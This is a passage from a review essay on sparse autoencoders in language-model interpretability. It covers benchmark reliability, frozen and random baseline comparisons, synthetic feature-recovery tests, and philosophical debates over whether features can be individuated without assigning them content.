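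The researchers conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they rely on whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen decoder came closest on sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder on everything else, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. The paper's own significance tests also favour the trained SAEs, which beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Three seeds are enough to detect only fairly large differences. For sparse probing, the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026, nearly as large as its lead of 0.029 over the frozen decoder.

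A further problem with RAVEL is that an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and its baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. In Llama, one frozen JumpReLU SAE had collapsed. It explained none of the variance and its latents predicted concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar scores at these layers probably mean only that hardly any edits worked. Layer 12 is more informative, and only the soft-frozen SAE scored about as well as the trained one there.

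### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The researchers calculate that a given feature has practically no chance (less than 10⁻³⁰⁰) of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting vectors. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't have learned meaningful directions. But a decoder vector doesn't have to reach a feature's exact direction to represent part of it. If its starting vector has a cosine of c with the feature, it can reach a cosine of

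$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

without breaking the rule. Even a starting vector at right angles to the feature can reach 0.6. The best of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a c of about 0.09, which allows a cosine of 0.67. This is only just below the threshold at which many studies count two latents as the same. A soft-frozen dictionary is therefore far from random, and its good scores are less surprising than they seem.

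The researchers also tried stricter limits. If each decoder vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting vector, the same calculation gives a highest possible cosine of about 0.40 with any given feature. RAVEL still reached 0.681 and sparse probing 0.637, although explained variance fell to 0.691. These two scores therefore tolerate decoder vectors that point mostly in arbitrary directions. This is expected for sparse probing, because the decoder vectors affect it only through training, and the encoder was free to learn.

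Ordinary SAEs also reconstruct their inputs well early in training, before their directions have moved far. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting values. Ghosh and colleagues' finding that reconstruction improves long before latents become reproducible may have the same cause.

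### The synthetic half of the study

The same researchers used known features to test whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right ones. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 present at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features to within a cosine of 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, but the other SAEs did not recover them.

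When some features were far rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to language models, where frozen TopK SAEs came about as close to the trained version as frozen SAEs of the other types did to theirs.

The features in this test occur independently, unlike those in real text. The researchers argue that more realistic data would only be harder. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

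If an SAE with mostly arbitrary directions gets the same RAVEL score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that the trained SAE's directions are the model's features. Both SAEs may still be good tools for editing facts, because an edit can succeed even if the model doesn't compute with the directions being edited.

### Which scores are reliable?

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One of the six is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of 5. Chanin first scored a single Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so all the variation came from the tests.

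| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

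The last column is about 3.9 times the standard deviation. If two SAEs, each scored once, differ by less than this, the difference could easily be noise. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. RAVEL's average score is very repeatable, but its cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02. These two scores must have moved in opposite directions, so when more edits succeeded, the edits also disturbed other attributes more.

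A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built artificial versions of three tests for SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features, and used them to score 35 SAEs. Automated interpretability and RAVEL have no such version because they require real language.

Sparse probing tracked the mean cosine similarity between latents and true features fairly well. With 16 latents per concept, the rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. Sparse probing can identify a bad SAE, but it has trouble ranking good ones because nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the mean cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

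The two scores based on removing latents did much worse:

| Latents removed | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

These are again rank correlations with the mean cosine. At the usual setting of 10, targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to quality. It correlated better with quality (0.42) when the test concerned features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that it measures something other than quality. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activations, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although its correlation at 10 looks acceptable. That correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic data, though with only five trained SAEs for each variant.

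Scores should also improve as an SAE trains. Chanin tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion tokens and found that both removal scores fell with training when the test removed 500 latents. For two of the four SAEs, spurious correlation removal fell even at the usual setting. Chanin advises against using either score.

Even the better scores were often unreliable for detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven could distinguish differences between the variants from noise with any confidence: four reconstruction measures, two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and RAVEL. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. When researchers compare similar SAEs with one training run each, the differences they find may therefore be due to the random seeds.

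Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but it can still be misleading. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 too low, the dictionary of true features had a higher reconstruction error than the distorted one that training produced.

### Trained dictionaries against fully random ones

The three frozen baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* each kept at least one trained part. Using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, Chanin tested a stricter control, in which the encoder and decoder were both random and only a single threshold was adjusted to match the trained SAE's L0. A second control kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder vectors among the latents.

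| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, few datasets, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

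The trained SAE beat the fully random one on all six scores. The evidence is weakest for targeted probe perturbation, where the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029. These results are consistent with those from the frozen baselines. Together they indicate that the scores can detect whether an SAE has learned something, but that an SAE with only some trained parts can reach much of a fully trained SAE's score.

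The random SAE also provides a baseline for each score. Its latents had learned nothing, but they reached an accuracy of 0.74 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5. The test picks the best latents out of thousands, and some random directions will happen to separate any two groups of texts. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with the difference between the two groups' average activations, four times the typical value.

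Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or automated interpretability scores beyond noise, so neither score can be used as evidence about the direction that a latent writes to the network. The RAVEL score can, at least at this layer, because shuffling reduced it to the level of the random SAE. Conversely, Li's copied SAEs, whose encoder vectors were moved to other latents, matched the originals perfectly in direction but not in effect.

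*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and preferably with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each score. A larger gap would be better evidence of learned features than a higher score. SAE developers had already accepted part of the criticism. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of their tasks, and Chanin concluded that the field needs better benchmarks.

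Some comparisons with random networks show large gaps. Heap and colleagues point out that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one in the work of Bricken and colleagues. In the chess experiments, SAEs also reconstructed the board far better from the trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because useful chess concepts, such as a fork by a knight, need not be rare. The network also has to work out where every piece stands from a list of moves, whereas a random network can pass on the word "small" without computing anything.

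The stability of latents between training runs also separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one in the control by Gerasimov and colleagues. Measuring stability requires many training runs but no labels or descriptions.

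## Can features be individuated without saying what they mean?

Researchers can measure a latent's direction, its stability between training runs and its effect on a network's output without knowing what it stands for. To count features, they also have to decide which differences between latents make them different features. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about brains and computers: whether one can pick out the states of a computing system without saying what those states represent. There are three main positions:

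- On the structural view, structure and causal role are enough.
- On the semantic view, many groupings of a system's states fit its structure equally well, and only what the states represent can determine which grouping is right.
- According to pragmatists, no grouping is right apart from the purpose for which someone describes the system.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be activity along some direction, and the content might be Arabic script. AI researchers use "feature" for both, so they can easily confuse the two.

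Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a vehicle as an internal state whose function is to carry content. By this definition, a state that stands for nothing isn't a vehicle. But one might be able to count vehicles without knowing what they stand for, much as one can count the words on a page in an unfamiliar language.

Counting also needs a rule for when one thing is the same as another. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that we can't say how many things are in a pile of playing cards without knowing whether to count cards or packs. He also held that we can refer to an object only if we have a criterion for recognising it as the same again. W. V. Quine made a similar demand with his slogan "no entity without identity", meaning that we shouldn't accept a kind of thing into our theories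 unless we can say when one instance is the same as another. A decoder cosine above 0.7 can't be such a rule for features, because similarity above a threshold isn't transitive.

### Two dictionaries for the same plane

Suppose some of a network's activation vectors are spread evenly in all directions across a plane. Dictionary A has the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites. Dictionary B has the same four vectors rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the activations doesn't change their distribution, so both dictionaries reconstruct them equally well with the same average sparsity.

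The two dictionaries still divide the plane differently. In A, the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same pair of active latents, while (3, −1) has a different pair. In B, (3, 1) has the same active latents as (3, −1), but not as (1, 3). Cosines don't help match the dictionaries, because every vector in A has a cosine of 0.71 with two vectors in B.

### Counting by structure and causal role

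The philosopher Frances Egan is a realist about representational vehicles, the states that bear content, but not about content itself. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes a computational theory as a mathematical model of a system's causal organisation. For an adding device, the theory maps some physical states to the numbers being added and others to their sum. Calling a state in the visual system a representation of an edge is a "gloss", an informal description that helps scientists connect the theory to the ability they want to explain. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

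Language models receive only token numbers. If the numbers for Arabic tokens had instead stood for tokens of an invented script, used in exactly the same way, training would have produced the same weights. The "Arabic" latent would have had the same direction, activations and effects, but different content.

Gualtiero Piccinini defends a related view of computation in general. According to *Computation without Representation*, a computation's functional properties, as specified by a mechanistic explanation, determine which computation it is, whatever content people assign to it. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) adds that one can define almost any standard example of a computing system without mentioning representation.

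Causal role can separate dictionaries A and B. Suppose that two neurons in a later layer depend on the activation vector (x₁, x₂) as follows:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

For the vector (3, 2), removing each of the active latents in turn has these effects:

| Latent removed | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) from A | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) from A | 2 | 0 |
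| (0.71, 0.71) from B | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) from B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each latent in A changes one neuron, and each latent in B changes both. If we prefer units with separate effects, A is the better dictionary, whatever p and q stand for. A reader of *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes features found by their local statistics from features found by their impact on the whole computation. A and B are tied on local statistics, so we choose between them by their impact.

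But the same network could also have two neurons that depend on B's axes in this way, and B would then have the separate effects for those neurons. A defender of the structural view can accept both results and say that the network computes with four axes in a two-dimensional plane. If the later layers respond only to the length of the activation vector, no axis has a special role, and the plane is the natural unit. Joshi and colleagues' definition of a feature as any subspace allows for this.

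Even on the structural view, researchers can't assume that the unit is a single direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking what remains stable when conditions change. One of its examples is the finding that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace.

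Neuroscientists have a similar problem. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace asks whether the vehicle in a neuron is a single electrical spike, a sequence of spikes or the rate of firing. Researchers believe a pattern is real partly because they find it again in other animals and with other instruments. Yet they have no agreed measure of when two patterns are the same, and they often set the boundaries by convention. They also ignore much of the variation, for example by averaging over neurons. Mace thinks this is good science but doesn't show that the resulting vehicles are real.

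Artificial networks remove one of the obstacles because researchers can change any activation precisely, whereas interventions in a brain are too coarse to isolate exactly what has an effect. But researchers still have to choose which combinations of activations to change. Mace cites criteria that the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed for artificial networks in 2007. A type of vehicle should capture some property by which the network performs its task, abstract away from particular weights and activation patterns, and be something that different networks trained on the same task could share. If training runs produce different axes but the same plane, the plane fits these criteria better than the axes do.

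### Does a unique grouping need content?

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that structure alone doesn't determine what a system computes. The example is a gate with two inputs and one output, each at a high or a low voltage:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | Low |

A gate whose output voltage is low only when both inputs are low computes OR if a high voltage counts as "true", and AND if a low voltage does. Shagrir imagines this gate in two mechanical arms, each with pressure sensors on the left and right. High voltages represent pressure in one arm and low voltages represent it in the other, so we would explain the first arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second's by saying that it computes AND. The gate is the same in both arms, so the difference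 must come from outside it. Shagrir proposes that it comes from what the voltages represent.

This example poses little problem for counting features, because the voltages fall into the same two groups on either reading and only the labels change. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* quotes Piccinini's reply that relabelling "does not alter how the system works". The equivalent for an SAE is reordering its latents, which changes nothing that matters.

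According to *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, the harder problem for Piccinini is how to group physical states. Suppose a gate has three voltages, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND if low and medium both count as 0, and OR if medium and high both count as 1. These two descriptions group the voltages differently, just as dictionaries A and B group activation vectors differently.

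One could reply that the gate has three states, and that both descriptions ignore a difference that affects the output. That reply works for three voltages but not for the plane, where every activation vector may have slightly different effects, so if every difference counted, each vector would be its own state and there would be no features left to count.

Knowing what the features mean doesn't obviously solve the problem of the plane either. Suppose x₁ is a shop's income and x₂ its costs, both measured relative to their averages. A's axes stand for income and costs. One of B's axes is proportional to profit (income minus costs), and the other to income plus costs, a measure of how much money passes through the business. Both dictionaries have a sensible interpretation, so interpretability can't be what makes one of them right.

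A defender of the semantic view would say that the network represents only one of these pairs, but we would then need a way to find out which. If the evidence is that later layers use income and costs separately, the causal facts may already settle the question. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) treats "externalism without content" as one of the main objections to the argument for the semantic view. He acknowledges that others explain the difference between the two arms without content, by appealing to the gate's immediate causes and effects or to facts about the environment.

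Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, give a different reason for thinking that vehicles depend on content. To find a vehicle, neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with some variable, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally assume that the activity represents that variable. They then revise their ideas about the content and the vehicle together. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this process to be only a gloss.

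In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the variable is not the content. The relation between neural activity and a stimulus is usually causal, and it is part of the theory whether or not anyone calls it representation. A guess about content may also help a scientist find a vehicle without that content being an essential property of the vehicle. SAEs support Egan's position here, because their training uses only activations, and researchers usually look for a latent's meaning after finding the latent.

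### Counting for a purpose

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. A neuron's firing can be described as a single event or as the result of ion channels opening and closing. Similarly, a weekday latent and separate latents for Monday and Tuesday could both be useful at different levels of detail, though such feature splitting looks like a failure if there is only one correct set of features.

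This argument doesn't extend to A and B, because neither dictionary is a more detailed version of the other. Williams and colleagues also defend explanatory pluralism, the view that science may need several models that divide the same system differently and serve different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A is better for changing p without changing q, while B is better for studying neurons that depend on B's axes.

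Under pragmatism, some answers are still better than others. Frege's pile has a definite number once someone asks for cards instead of packs. Once someone wants to control p alone, A is better than B because of the network's weights, which don't depend on what anyone wants. The defender of the structural view can therefore list every such fact and let others choose the ones they need. Pragmatism has a stronger case where the list would be very long, for instance if different neurons in later layers depended on hundreds of different axes in the plane.

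Egan also gives scientists' purposes a role, though mainly in assigning content. In a comment on her summary, she discusses a state in a frog's brain that correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Scientists may take the state to represent any of these, depending on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the way it catches prey. She adds that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. Another commenter objected that, if so, purposes must affect which mechanisms scientists identify as well as which content they assign. Mace and Roskies likewise suspect that Egan's position will become either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or full realism. Egan replies that she has independent reasons for her realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content.

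Shagrir (2006) combined pragmatism with the semantic view, arguing that whether something is a computer depends on one's perspective and that classifying its states requires reference to their content.

Pragmatism is a problem for anyone trying to make a model safe by listing all its features, because a list drawn up for one purpose might leave out units that matter for another.

### Grindrod on word meanings and countable features

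The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod needs features to be countable for a different reason. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, he defends a holistic picture of word meaning, on which a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. He presents this as the picture language models suggest, but doesn't claim that it must be true of human language.

Language models place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod treats meaning as a network of similarities between words, so two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. The positions themselves can't be the meanings, since two models may have different axes and even different numbers of dimensions.

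SAEs suggest a rival view in which words are built from more basic meanings. "King" might combine masculine, royal and leader, and it would be close to "queen" because they share some of these parts. According to one argument, this view must be right because an SAE reproduces an activation vector by adding up the contributions of its active latents, which must therefore be the vector's parts.

Grindrod replies by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet cut into ten columns of equal width. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could reassemble words from them. Words with a column in common would share a property of ink and paper, not of meaning. Likewise, reconstructing activations from latents doesn't show that the latents are parts of meanings.

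In this analogy, anyone can count the different columns without knowing English, but cutting the sheets into twelve columns would give a different number. Some cuts are better than others. If every letter has the same width, cutting between letters produces about 26 distinct pieces, far fewer than cutting through them, and someone who knew no English could discover this. The letters would be good units for describing the printed words, although most of them mean nothing by themselves. This favours the structural view of counting, even if Grindrod is right that structure does not reveal meaning.

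Grindrod then examines actual latents, starting with an easy case, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues were noticeably active for this word. The most active responds to forms of "grow" and carries nearly all of the word's core meaning. The other three describe its role in the sentence. They respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that often come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. In a random sample of 25 latents from Gemma Scope, he finds topics such as roofs, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are far too specific to be the basic ingredients of meaning.

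The philosopher Jerry Fodor's older objection to definitions also applies here. If "red" means coloured plus something else, that something else must already pick out exactly the red things, so "coloured" adds nothing. Another difficulty is that latents are active to different degrees, and it is unclear what half the usual amount of "royal" would mean. Grindrod doesn't commit himself to an answer.

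Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units in addition to words, rather than parts of word meanings. Holism can therefore include them as extra nodes in the network of similarities, if they are countable. But a latent is a direction, and there is always another direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and Grindrod finds it hard to see how they could form a network of connected nodes. He answers that meanings are discrete, or mostly so, even though the space is continuous; nobody expects, for example, to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

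Grindrod compares models by nearest neighbours, so his nodes have to be discrete, with gaps between them. Countability in the mathematical sense doesn't guarantee this. A set is countable if one can number its members first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but there is always another fraction between any two, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour.

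Any single dictionary meets this condition, because it has a finite number of decoder vectors. An SAE with 16,384 latents and another with 65,536 would each give a definite network, so the argument doesn't require a unique count. Grindrod also declines to rely on Leask and colleagues' conclusion that there is no canonical set of features, arguing that it is preliminary and concerns only two SAEs (although their stitching experiments used eight).

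A definite count of the features in each dictionary is still not enough to compare them. Two models can give "king" the same neighbours because both contain the same words. Latents in separate dictionaries have no common names, so we need to know which ones correspond before we can compare their neighbours. Otherwise, the holist faces a new version of Fodor and Ernest Lepore's problem of how to compare meanings across different spaces. Grindrod's argument therefore requires a criterion for when latents in different dictionaries are the same, but not a correct number of features.

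If the network contained the latents of every good dictionary, we wouldn't have to choose between dictionaries. In the plane, however, it would then contain infinitely many latents, which Grindrod wants to rule out, because every rotation of A is as good as A. He would have to say that only some rotations have meaningful axes. His appeal to salt and air conditioning does this by using our sense of what is meaningful to create gaps that the geometry doesn't have. He therefore relies on meaning to tell latents apart, even though he denies that they are parts of meanings.

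That method works badly for continuous concepts. Between any two shades on a colour circle there is another meaningful shade. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as the height at which someone counts as "tall". How much this matters depends on how many of a model's concepts are continuous, like colour, rather than discrete, like salt.

### Must a feature be interpretable?

Grindrod mentions Smith's related criticism from 2024 that some latents may be composites of others. Smith's main target was the "strong feature hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions in its activation space, which Smith calls atoms, and each atom has a single meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a long enough list of atoms and their meanings would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions,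 but doubts that they represent everything this way.

He also argues that an atom need not be interpretable. A program that repeats a step may use a counter to count the repetitions. The counter has an exact role but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts on which it was active would probably not understand it, but it would still be a unit that the network computes with. This is a good argument for the structural view, though Egan could say that the counter has a mathematical content, the number of repetitions so far.

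Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific. A description based on such texts can therefore be wrong about what a latent does in a particular computation.

The network may also represent some things tacitly, without an atom for them. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program may choose one move over another because searching many moves ahead led to better positions on average, yet have no internal state that represents this reason. Even a complete count of explicit features would then leave out part of what the network can do, perhaps including pursuing a goal.

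Readers of Smith's argument asked how to test the hypothesis. One thought that existing methods couldn't distinguish a network whose atoms nobody can interpret from a network that doesn't compute with atoms. Smith proposed looking for a structure that has a clear function but can't be described by single directions. He cited circular features as evidence that not all features are one-dimensional, but warned that people could defend the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

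A reader then suggested that a transformer's non-linear feedforward blocks are already counterexamples. Smith thought this was the most straightforward reading, but explained that the toy-model account of superposition treats these blocks as approximately manipulating directions, with everything else acting like noise. Another reply asked for a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on human interpretation, which the structural view would have to supply.

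Smith later became more confident that the strong hypothesis is false. If a network understood a concept by activating a feature for it, we would still have to explain how the feature understands the concept, and so on without end. He thinks a version that leaves out interpretation is easier to defend, but he is still sceptical of it.

### Does causal effect bring meaning back in?

Comparing the effects of features does not by itself require interpreting them. Li compared the effects of removing two latents by subtracting one list of output changes from the other. The activations of neurons p and q are likewise just numbers that go up or down.

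The researcher must choose the inputs, the outputs and the way to remove a latent, and each choice can change the result. For example, dictionary A does better on neurons p and q, but B may do better on others. These choices bring in the researcher's purposes, which supports the pragmatist view more than the semantic one.

Showing that a component has an effect also doesn't establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing a component makes a difference) from causal role (the operation the component performs). The measured effect of disabling a part depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part itself. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird from singing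 normally, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's causal role by stating what operation it might perform and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. For p, the operation is to subtract 1 from x₁ and replace negative results with zero. This description involves content only in Egan's mathematical sense, so it doesn't require deciding whether x₁ stands for income.

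Researchers do need to consider meaning when they compare models with different vocabularies. For example, they need a translation to see that Ognev and colleagues' rock-layer latent had similar effects in Gemma and Qwen.

Interpretation is also needed when the effect of interest is defined in terms of meaning. A researcher who wants to know whether A or B is better for removing deception must first decide which outputs are deceptive. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which excludes jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. The researcher can't draw that distinction from a list of output changes alone. Egan accepts that scientists use meaning to describe the abilities they want to explain, but denies that the explanation must also use it. On her view, the researcher needs meaning to choose the outputs, but can then compare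 how A and B affect them without assigning content to any latent.
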